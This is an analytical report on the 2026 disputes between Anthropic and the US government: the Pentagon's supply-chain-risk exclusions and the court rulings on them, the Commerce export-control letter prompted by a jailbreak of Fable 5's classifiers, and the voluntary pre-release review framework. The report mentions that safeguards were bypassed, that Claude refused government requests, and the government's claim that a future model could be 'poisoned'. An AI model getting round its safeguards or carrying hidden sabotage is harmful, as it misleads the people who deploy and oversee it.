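Under § 3252, the Pentagon can skip the usual procedure for barring a contractor, but Congress added other safeguards in its place. The secretary must first consult procurement officials. He must also report to the relevant congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not have worked. The Pentagon's own regulations also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk.

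Both February 27 announcements went beyond § 3252. As Just Security explained at the time, the law is narrow and is meant to protect the military's most sensitive systems. It does not let the secretary remove a supplier from other agencies or forbid defence contractors to use that supplier in work unrelated to those systems.

Section 3252 contains a clause limiting court review, which could have ended the California case at the outset. Lawfare argued that the clause might bar review only of the government's decisions about what information to withhold. Even if read more broadly, the clause covers only actions taken under the statute, so a company can still argue that officials went beyond what the statute allows.

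### The California rulings

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. In California, it challenged the § 3252 designation and the two social media announcements, and Judge Lin temporarily blocked all three on March 26. According to Ian Duncan's Washington Post article *Judge Blocks Pentagon Order Branding Anthropic a National Security Risk*, she called it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

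The injunction was fairly modest, restoring the situation as of February 27, before the announcements, and leaving the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means (Lin, 2026). The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on April 2. It did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

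Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. By then she had the government's official record of its decision, which she called "slim". She found for Anthropic on most of its claims.

**Retaliation.** The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for their speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them. Lin relied on the language of the two posts and on Michael's complaints about the press. She also pointed out that Claude's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon kept approving the company for more sensitive work. Nobody had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the argument became public.

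Lin also gave weight to the government's other dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential, and Michael had kept negotiating after he had labelled it a threat. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, began using Mythos around the same time. These events could suggest that Hegseth used the label to get the contract he wanted. That explanation would not help the government much, because neither statute mentions bargaining pressure as a reason to exclude a supplier.

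Lin read the statutory definition in § 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or being stubborn about a contract. She said she would have reached the same conclusion even with "maximum deference" to the Pentagon's judgement, because it had given no concrete reason to expect sabotage.

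Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but Lin found no sign that anyone had examined them. The obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to use its normal purchasing powers to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with this. The government's lawyers replied that those powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had never raised this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to address it.

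Michael had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract. He told the court that his office had taken over this work for AI after a reorganisation in 2025. The regulation still assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence, and Lin held that the Pentagon had broken its own rule. The breach mattered because the rule would have given the assessment to someone who was not in a dispute with the company.

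**Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to see or answer the case against it beforehand. Lin thought this mattered because the main fear in Michael's memorandum rested on a mistake about how the technology works. Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or switch it off. Installing a new version means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon tests each version first. The government produced no evidence to the contrary.

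The government's explanation changed during the case. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates. By the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned". Lin treated the shift as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext.

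They also had trouble defending Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. They conceded that no statute authorised the order, then asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it because he had no power to give it. She refused, noting that he had said it took effect immediately and had never withdrawn it.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's announcement violated the separation of powers, because the company had not shown that he lacked any constitutional authority for it. She also found that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, had taken only interim steps, so Anthropic could not challenge those steps under one of the laws it relied on. But she set aside the designation, permanently barred the government from enforcing the announcements, and refused to suspend her ruling for even a week. Michigan Public's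 *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the decision.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In the Washington case, three judges of the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while they reviewed the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that after the two early rulings Anthropic could work with other agencies but not with the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude except in their Pentagon work.

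The D.C. Circuit then ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a risk of the kind the statute covers. He started from the fact that Anthropic openly trains its values into the model. For example, the company has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a written constitution of general principles. Katsas noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

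The majority held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then giving it a fair opportunity to object. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, but the majority relied on the exception for urgent cases. Anthropic had questioned the urgency, pointing out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

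On the First Amendment claim, the majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not because it supported stricter regulation of AI. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court found that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job and that he had not exceeded his authority.

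When the court heard arguments in May, Henderson described the Pentagon's conduct as "spectacular overreach". *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026) attributed the phrase to her and reported that both sides faced hard questions. In June, she opposed asking the parties for another round of briefs, which they did not finish until August.

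Other critics have focused on how the majority read the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their decision. He argues that Congress's statements while it was writing the law show that it had different threats in mind. The ruling's scope is also a problem, because every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If refusals can amount to a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could probably make the same finding about any of them. In their request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyers similarly complain that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive.

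### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the answer is the wording of the two statutes. Under § 3252, the danger must come from "an adversary", so the government had to treat an American company with a top secret clearance as an enemy. Under § 4713, the 2018 law, it can come from "any person". That law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which is easier to apply to a supplier's design choices than § 3252's term, "subvert".

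The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the president's and Hegseth's announcements, and the government accepted that she should consider everything together. The ban covered bodies such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has no part in fighting wars, and was difficult to defend as a security measure. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, a much more ordinary restriction for a defence ministry to seek.

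The judges also disagreed about the technology. Lin focused on whether Anthropic could do anything to Claude after delivery, and it turned out that it could not. Katsas worried more about how the model might behave because of its training. His concern is reasonable, because a commander needs to know whether a system will refuse an order. But the evidence in California suggests that the Pentagon had ways to find out, since it tested each model on the kinds of tasks it planned to use the model for. One refusal that the government cited repeatedly involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

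Michael's memorandum could support both courts' views of the Pentagon's motive. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when the company took the argument to the press. The majority treated the refusal as the cause. Lin asked whether the Pentagon would have gone so far if Anthropic had refused quietly, and the government failed to persuade her that it would have. Her question seems better for detecting retaliation, because officials who want to punish a critic can usually also point to a real disagreement.

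The rulings conflict most directly on advance notice. In August, the D.C. Circuit held in a case about the Chinese lidar maker Hesai that the Pentagon must warn a company before labelling it a "Chinese military company", unless it can show a particular need to act quickly. Lin relied on that decision nine days later and saw no reason to treat Anthropic differently. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted notice after the fact in Anthropic's case.

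Anthropic might still have won on all these points if one court had reviewed both exclusions. But only the D.C. Circuit can review actions taken under § 4713, so Lin could not rule on the second exclusion. An agency that can choose between the two laws can therefore influence which judges will review its decision. By using both, the Pentagon ensured that losing in one court would not end Anthropic's exclusion.

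### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon did not have to change its policy after its defeats in California, because the other exclusion stayed in force throughout. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the April ruling in Washington a "resounding victory for military readiness". Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider, which it had a right to do. By June 4, three months after the exclusion began, the Pentagon had decided to keep it in place. The court combined a second petition from the company with the first. Both cases were still undecided that month when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

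On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its active judges. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not ruled on it by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He counts three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but Anthropic can also point to a dissent, a conflicting decision in California and the ruling on Hesai.

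For now, the government cannot enforce the president's ban or Hegseth's order to contractors, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

### What judicial review achieved

The speed of review depended on whether a judge would act before hearing the whole case. Judge Lin blocked the government's actions in 17 days and took 171 to reach a final decision. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days, even though it had agreed to expedite the case. The deadline for removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems was at the start of September, more than three weeks before that court ruled. Even if Anthropic had won there, the Pentagon might already have finished replacing Claude.

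The delay cost Anthropic some business. More than a hundred corporate customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government replied that revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

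The lawsuits were more successful at revealing the reasons for the decision. Anthropic first saw the documents behind the designation after it sued. The public can now read Michael's memorandum, three months of emails between him and Amodei, and Hegseth's notices to Congress. The file also includes a report on Anthropic that an outside firm completed two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks that the Pentagon later cited.

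Excluding Anthropic does not seem to have required secrecy. The government filed the entire record on the court's public docket and never showed that sensitive information had prevented it from warning the company. The usual argument for deciding such matters in private, that an open process would expose intelligence, therefore hardly applied.

The cases also made officials face questions that they could otherwise have avoided. At one hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract purely to stop public criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Under questioning and in written arguments, the government made two concessions that it probably would not have made at a press conference. It dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and it admitted that Hegseth's order to contractors had no basis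 in statute.

Even so, neither court penalised the officials responsible. Lin's order undid what they had done and forbade them to repeat it. In Bovens's terms, the officials had to explain themselves and a court passed judgement, but the consequences applied only to their decision.

Congress could have examined the matter much earlier. In March, Just Security had urged congressional overseers not to take the misuse of such a power lightly. Hegseth notified the committees when he made the designation, as § 3252 requires, but his six identical letters omitted the required discussion of less intrusive measures. The committees did not ask for it. The government argued in court that their silence made the omission harmless. Lin disagreed, reasoning that nobody could know what the committees would have done with information they never received.

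## The export-control letter that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic's lawsuits put the Pentagon's reasons on the public record. The Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026 led to no similar disclosure, because the government withdrew it after 18 days without publishing its evidence. On June 12, Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) noted how odd it was that the Commerce Department judged Anthropic's AI too dangerous for foreigners after the Pentagon had judged it too dangerous for the government to use.

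### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organisations, for defending software against attack. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra protections against hackers, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous.

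Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, or a way around the protections. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the next 24 hours as a scramble. On Friday, June 12, the administration gave Anthropic an ultimatum. Fortune (2026) reported that the company failed, in a flurry of calls, to persuade officials that the jailbreak was minor.

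At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night.

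Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday, June 15, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but left Fable 5 restricted. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

### Why everyone lost access

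In export law, a "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The restriction therefore covered many people living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address shows only a user's rough location and not their citizenship. Many businesses also build Anthropic's models into their own products, so Anthropic may never deal directly with the user.

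Lutnick gave the company no notice. With a few weeks' warning, it could perhaps have collected proof of status from its larger customers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown prompted more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, to ask the government to lift the ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from the people who find and fix security flaws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

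Rozenshtein noted that the rule on employees, by barring foreign staff from a model, could keep out some of the researchers best able to fix the flaw that worried the government.

### The security reason and Anthropic's reply

The reason Lutnick gave in the letter, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He did not explain what had made this likely. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details and that officials had so far given it only verbal evidence.

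The public heard most of the government's case from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, the former White House adviser. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. Part of the dispute was about how Anthropic had responded to the request. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken it seriously enough. Another official said the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

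Anthropic's reply was mainly technical. After two weeks of testing, it reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If Anthropic is right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence officers would not have denied them any capability that Amazon had demonstrated.

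The government's best argument holds regardless of those particular flaws. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Only the safeguards keep those abilities from the public, so evidence that they can fail is worrying even if the first output to get through is harmless.

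Anthropic answers that it had expected small failures and designed for them. It set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent as a margin of safety, and it says the Amazon technique bypassed only the blocks in that margin. It knew of no "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, though it thinks somebody will probably find one eventually.

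Anthropic's comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to test, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its later account was less favorable to the company. On June 12 it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It did not mention the exploit code until June 30.

### How an is-informed letter works

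The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally uses is-informed letters to restrict particular sales. Just Security explains that BIS has sent them fairly often to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, telling them they need a licence to supply specific customers in China. Public restrictions often follow. A private letter suits restrictions on particular sales because it takes effect at once, without giving the customer advance notice to stock up.

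An export-control letter binds only the company that receives it, while a published export rule applies to every company in the same position and can be read by anyone. Congress also gets advance notice of a published rule under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section.

An exporter starts the licensing process by applying for permission for a particular transaction. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy then review the application alongside BIS. An is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement without requiring approval from any of those three departments.

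Lutnick's letter told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but an application would have been unlikely to succeed. He cited, among other provisions, section 744.22 of the export regulations, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security instructs officials to review applications "with a presumption of denial". Lutnick later restored access to Mythos 5 by exempting a list of organisations, and the government then removed the licence requirement altogether. There is no public sign that it ever issued Anthropic a licence, so the other three departments probably never played their usual formal role in the decision.

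### Is a reply from a hosted model an export?

Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning it runs on servers Anthropic controls or rents, and customers reach it over the internet. The legal dispute is about whether anything leaves the country, or reaches a foreigner, when a customer types a question and gets an answer.

The model probably falls within the export regulations, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers "all items in the United States", with some exclusions. One is for published software, and according to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on it. That defence looks weak, because Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 and never published the model. Still, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says this would be the first time the department had treated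 a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run a copy.

The harder step is to show that an export took place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* rule, section 734.13 of the regulations, covers sending an item out of the country "in any manner". It also covers a deemed export, which means releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats that release as an export to the person's home country. The letter applied to people in quite different positions under this rule:

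- Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Some of them work directly with the weights. Giving them that access is probably a release of technology, so the government's case is strongest here.
- Customers abroad. The weights stay on the server and only the reply crosses the border. The government has to show either that the reply is itself a controlled item or that remote use counts as sending the model.
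- Foreign customers inside the United States. Nothing crosses a border, so the government has to show that answering a question releases the model's technology or source code.

For both groups of customers, the department's past statements help Anthropic. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

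The government can answer that an agency may change its mind about what its rules mean, particularly when the technology is new, and that a bill passed by only one chamber is weak evidence of what an older statute means. Its regulations also warn exporters not to treat advisory opinions as rulings on whether an item falls under export control. But that warning is about which items the rules cover and does not directly address whether remote use is an export.

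Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and computers run a converted version called object code. The rule on deemed exports covers source code "but not object code", even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with great effort, work back from object code to source code. Harvard Law Review argues that a hosted model is similar. A determined user might extract something of the model from its answers, but that possibility does not make every answer a release.

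The comparison is useful only for people inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is still an export because an item has left the country. So the comparison helps a foreign student in Boston more than a company in Paris, which would have to argue that no part of the model was sent to it.

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. The government could argue that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability this way without touching its weights, so access amounts to release. Anthropic would find this hard to dismiss, since it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have distilled its own models. But because distillation takes so many questions, it is a good reason to limit heavy or suspicious use and a much weaker reason to block ordinary users, such as a Canadian lawyer with a single question.

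Rozenshtein has suggested that some of a model's replies might themselves be controlled technology, a theory that avoids the problem of release. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. A reply containing working attack code might therefore qualify, and sending it to Paris would then be an export even if the weights stayed in America.

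This is probably the government's best argument about customers, but it fits Lutnick's letter badly. He imposed the licence requirement on the two models but named no controlled items that their replies might help someone build. Most replies have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so to justify a complete ban, the government would have to argue that nobody could tell in advance which replies would be dangerous. The legal question would then depend on whether Fable 5's safeguards worked, which was the original dispute between the two sides.

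No court appears to have decided these questions by early December 2026. The department had good grounds under the wording of the rules to control the weights and an arguable case for controlling dangerous replies, but a weak case against ordinary use by foreigners living in the United States.

### The provisions behind the letter

Even if using the model is an export, the department needed a power to restrict it. Lutnick cited two, and each has a condition he may not have met.

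Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence where it sees "an unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The users covered are the intelligence arms of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, and the use must involve listed military items.

Lutnick applied this power worldwide. In his defence, the section also covers diversion, and a Chinese agency could easily open an account through a front company in a friendly country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis. But the section refers to "specific exports", and the firm found no precedent for using it against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models would make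 possible.

The other power is in section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2018 to deal with emerging technologies. It allows interim controls and expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required, which describes the June letter quite well. However, the power applies only to technology that the government has already identified through a process that involves several departments and must include a public comment period. The government does not appear to have cited any such finding covering Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it sent the letter three days after their release.

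Section 4817 also forbids the commerce secretary to use it against material that Congress has protected under the main sanctions law, which includes "informational materials". The statute Lutnick cited refers to that protection directly, although Harvard Law Review describes the export regulations as lacking it. This exception could matter if the government tries this again, but it is an open question whether a model or its replies count as informational material.

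Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative: that BIS publish a temporary control on any model above a stated technical threshold. Every developer would then know what worried the government. This would take longer than writing a letter because officials would first have to agree on the threshold.

### Who could challenge the letter

Anthropic had no formal hearing before the letter took effect. Afterwards, it could apply for a licence from the department that had imposed the requirement. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most administrative procedure law, including the part companies usually use to sue federal agencies.

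The National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, observed that under an earlier export law, exporters could get a review of a penalty far more easily than of an ordinary administrative decision. If the same is true now, Anthropic's surest route to a hearing would have been to disobey the letter and wait to be charged. This was hardly a realistic option because the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only weeks before, so it negotiated instead.

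Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that builds AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada, filed the first lawsuit on June 23 in the federal court in Washington. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reported that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion told the court that each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot.

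In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, Legion argued that the department had exceeded its statutory powers, which is the kind of claim the exemption still allows. It also argued that Fable 5 and its replies are protected informational materials. The government could give the obvious answer that Lutnick had restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic had chosen to cut off everyone else.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it wanted. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, though they can make an exception if the government could easily do the same thing again. The case appears to have had no reported ruling by early December 2026.

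Four House members, two Democrats and two Republicans, acted faster than the courts. On June 18 they sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other available models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the restriction and who would decide. They requested answers by June 26 and offered to hear secret material in a classified meeting. The questions were good, but four members cannot compel a reply by letter.

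Lutnick's choice of section 4817 gives the department one firm duty, which is to report to eight congressional committees at least every 180 days on its actions under that section. A report covering the June letter should reach the committees by about December 9, though the statute does not require the department to publish it.

### Kessler before the House

The fullest public questioning of an official came on July 14, two weeks after the models had returned. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee to ask for more money. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), proposes raising enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. It does not mention Anthropic, but committee members raised the matter.

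Kessler told them that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process as licences. His position is a fair reading of section 744.22, which mentions no other department, but it is harder to reconcile with section 4817, which requires several departments to help identify the technology before anyone controls it.

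Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked about the reported call from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the call, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said it was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre.

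This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts could both be true, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap and Anthropic does not give the dates of the tests. But CAISI's assessment is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it supported the letter.

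The letter is also a clear example of Bovens's problem of many hands, because several people and agencies handled the evidence and the decision. Amazon's warning reportedly went to the Treasury, the White House argued with Anthropic by phone, Lutnick signed the letter, and the official who had to explain it to Congress said that the technical work had been done elsewhere.

Members of both parties were uneasy, for different reasons. Jayapal objected to enforcement that officials seemed to be improvising. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the bureau's policies rather than paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national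 security". Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, was annoyed that the bureau had not acted on a letter from four committee chairmen about other high-risk technologies, such as undersea cables.

Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic for cooperating but doubted that the government could make the next company do the same. Kessler answered that developers have now seen what could happen if they ignore Executive Order 14409, because the bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models. The order describes its approach as voluntary, but since June a company deciding whether to take part has to consider that refusing might lead to a similar letter.

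*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler also described the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for the whole government and said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. The hearing ended without any finding against the department, and by then the restrictions were no longer in effect.

### What Anthropic agreed to

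The clearest change was a new classifier for Fable 5, which Anthropic worked on with the government. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding.

Anthropic announced four broader commitments on June 30:

- It will give chosen government bodies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and provide staff to help with the testing.
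- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and supply a "significant" amount of computing power.
- It will help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for the companies that make frontier models.

The company says these combine work it was already doing with new proposals. It does not say whether the government demanded any of them in return for lifting the controls. The measures are also rather loose, since the announcement does not specify how early the access will be or how much computing power counts as significant.

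Lutnick's description is vaguer still. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes his June 26 letter, in which he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He did not elaborate, so the commitment on releases could mean only telling officials before a launch, or it could mean giving them a say in its timing. When the controls ended, he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. He has not published a test that would show other companies how to achieve that alignment.

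The June 26 letter also shows that Lutnick wanted to keep control over who had access. It listed the approved organisations in an annex, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, which broke the news of the letter, reported that it did not mention Fable 5. The licence requirement was gone four days after the letter, but Anthropic said that day that it was still coordinating with the government over which other organisations, in the United States and abroad, could have Mythos 5.

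## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of June 12 applied to one company. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier, covered AI developers in general and was less strict, letting them choose whether to show a powerful new model to the government before releasing it. Officials finished the rules for this review by August 1 and described them to the largest companies on August 4, but had still not published them by early December 2026.

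### The terms of the order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers the review of models in roughly a page. It gave three departments sixty days to set up the review: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

Their first task was to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, or both.

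Their second task was to design a voluntary framework together with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is building is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", with protection for its trade secrets;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to help them defend critical infrastructure.

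The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though people often describe them as a wait before public release. It sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before everyone else gets it.

Two clauses limit the order's legal force. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5(c) gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept its model for 50 days instead of 30.

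The licensing disclaimer covers only powers that someone might read into the order's own section on model review, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. So Lutnick did not breach the order's wording when he restricted Anthropic's models under export law.

An earlier draft would have given the government much longer access, 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Newsday quotes Trump's explanation that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The draft was voluntary too, but The Washington Times (2026) noted that the signed version explicitly rules out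 treating the review as a licensing requirement. Trump signed that version on June 2 without a ceremony.

Some critics thought the order was already too weak. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

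### GPT-5.6, the first known case

OpenAI is the first company known to have held back a release for this kind of review. It showed officials what its GPT-5.6 models could do and then, at their request, limited the June 26 launch, five weeks before the framework was complete. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

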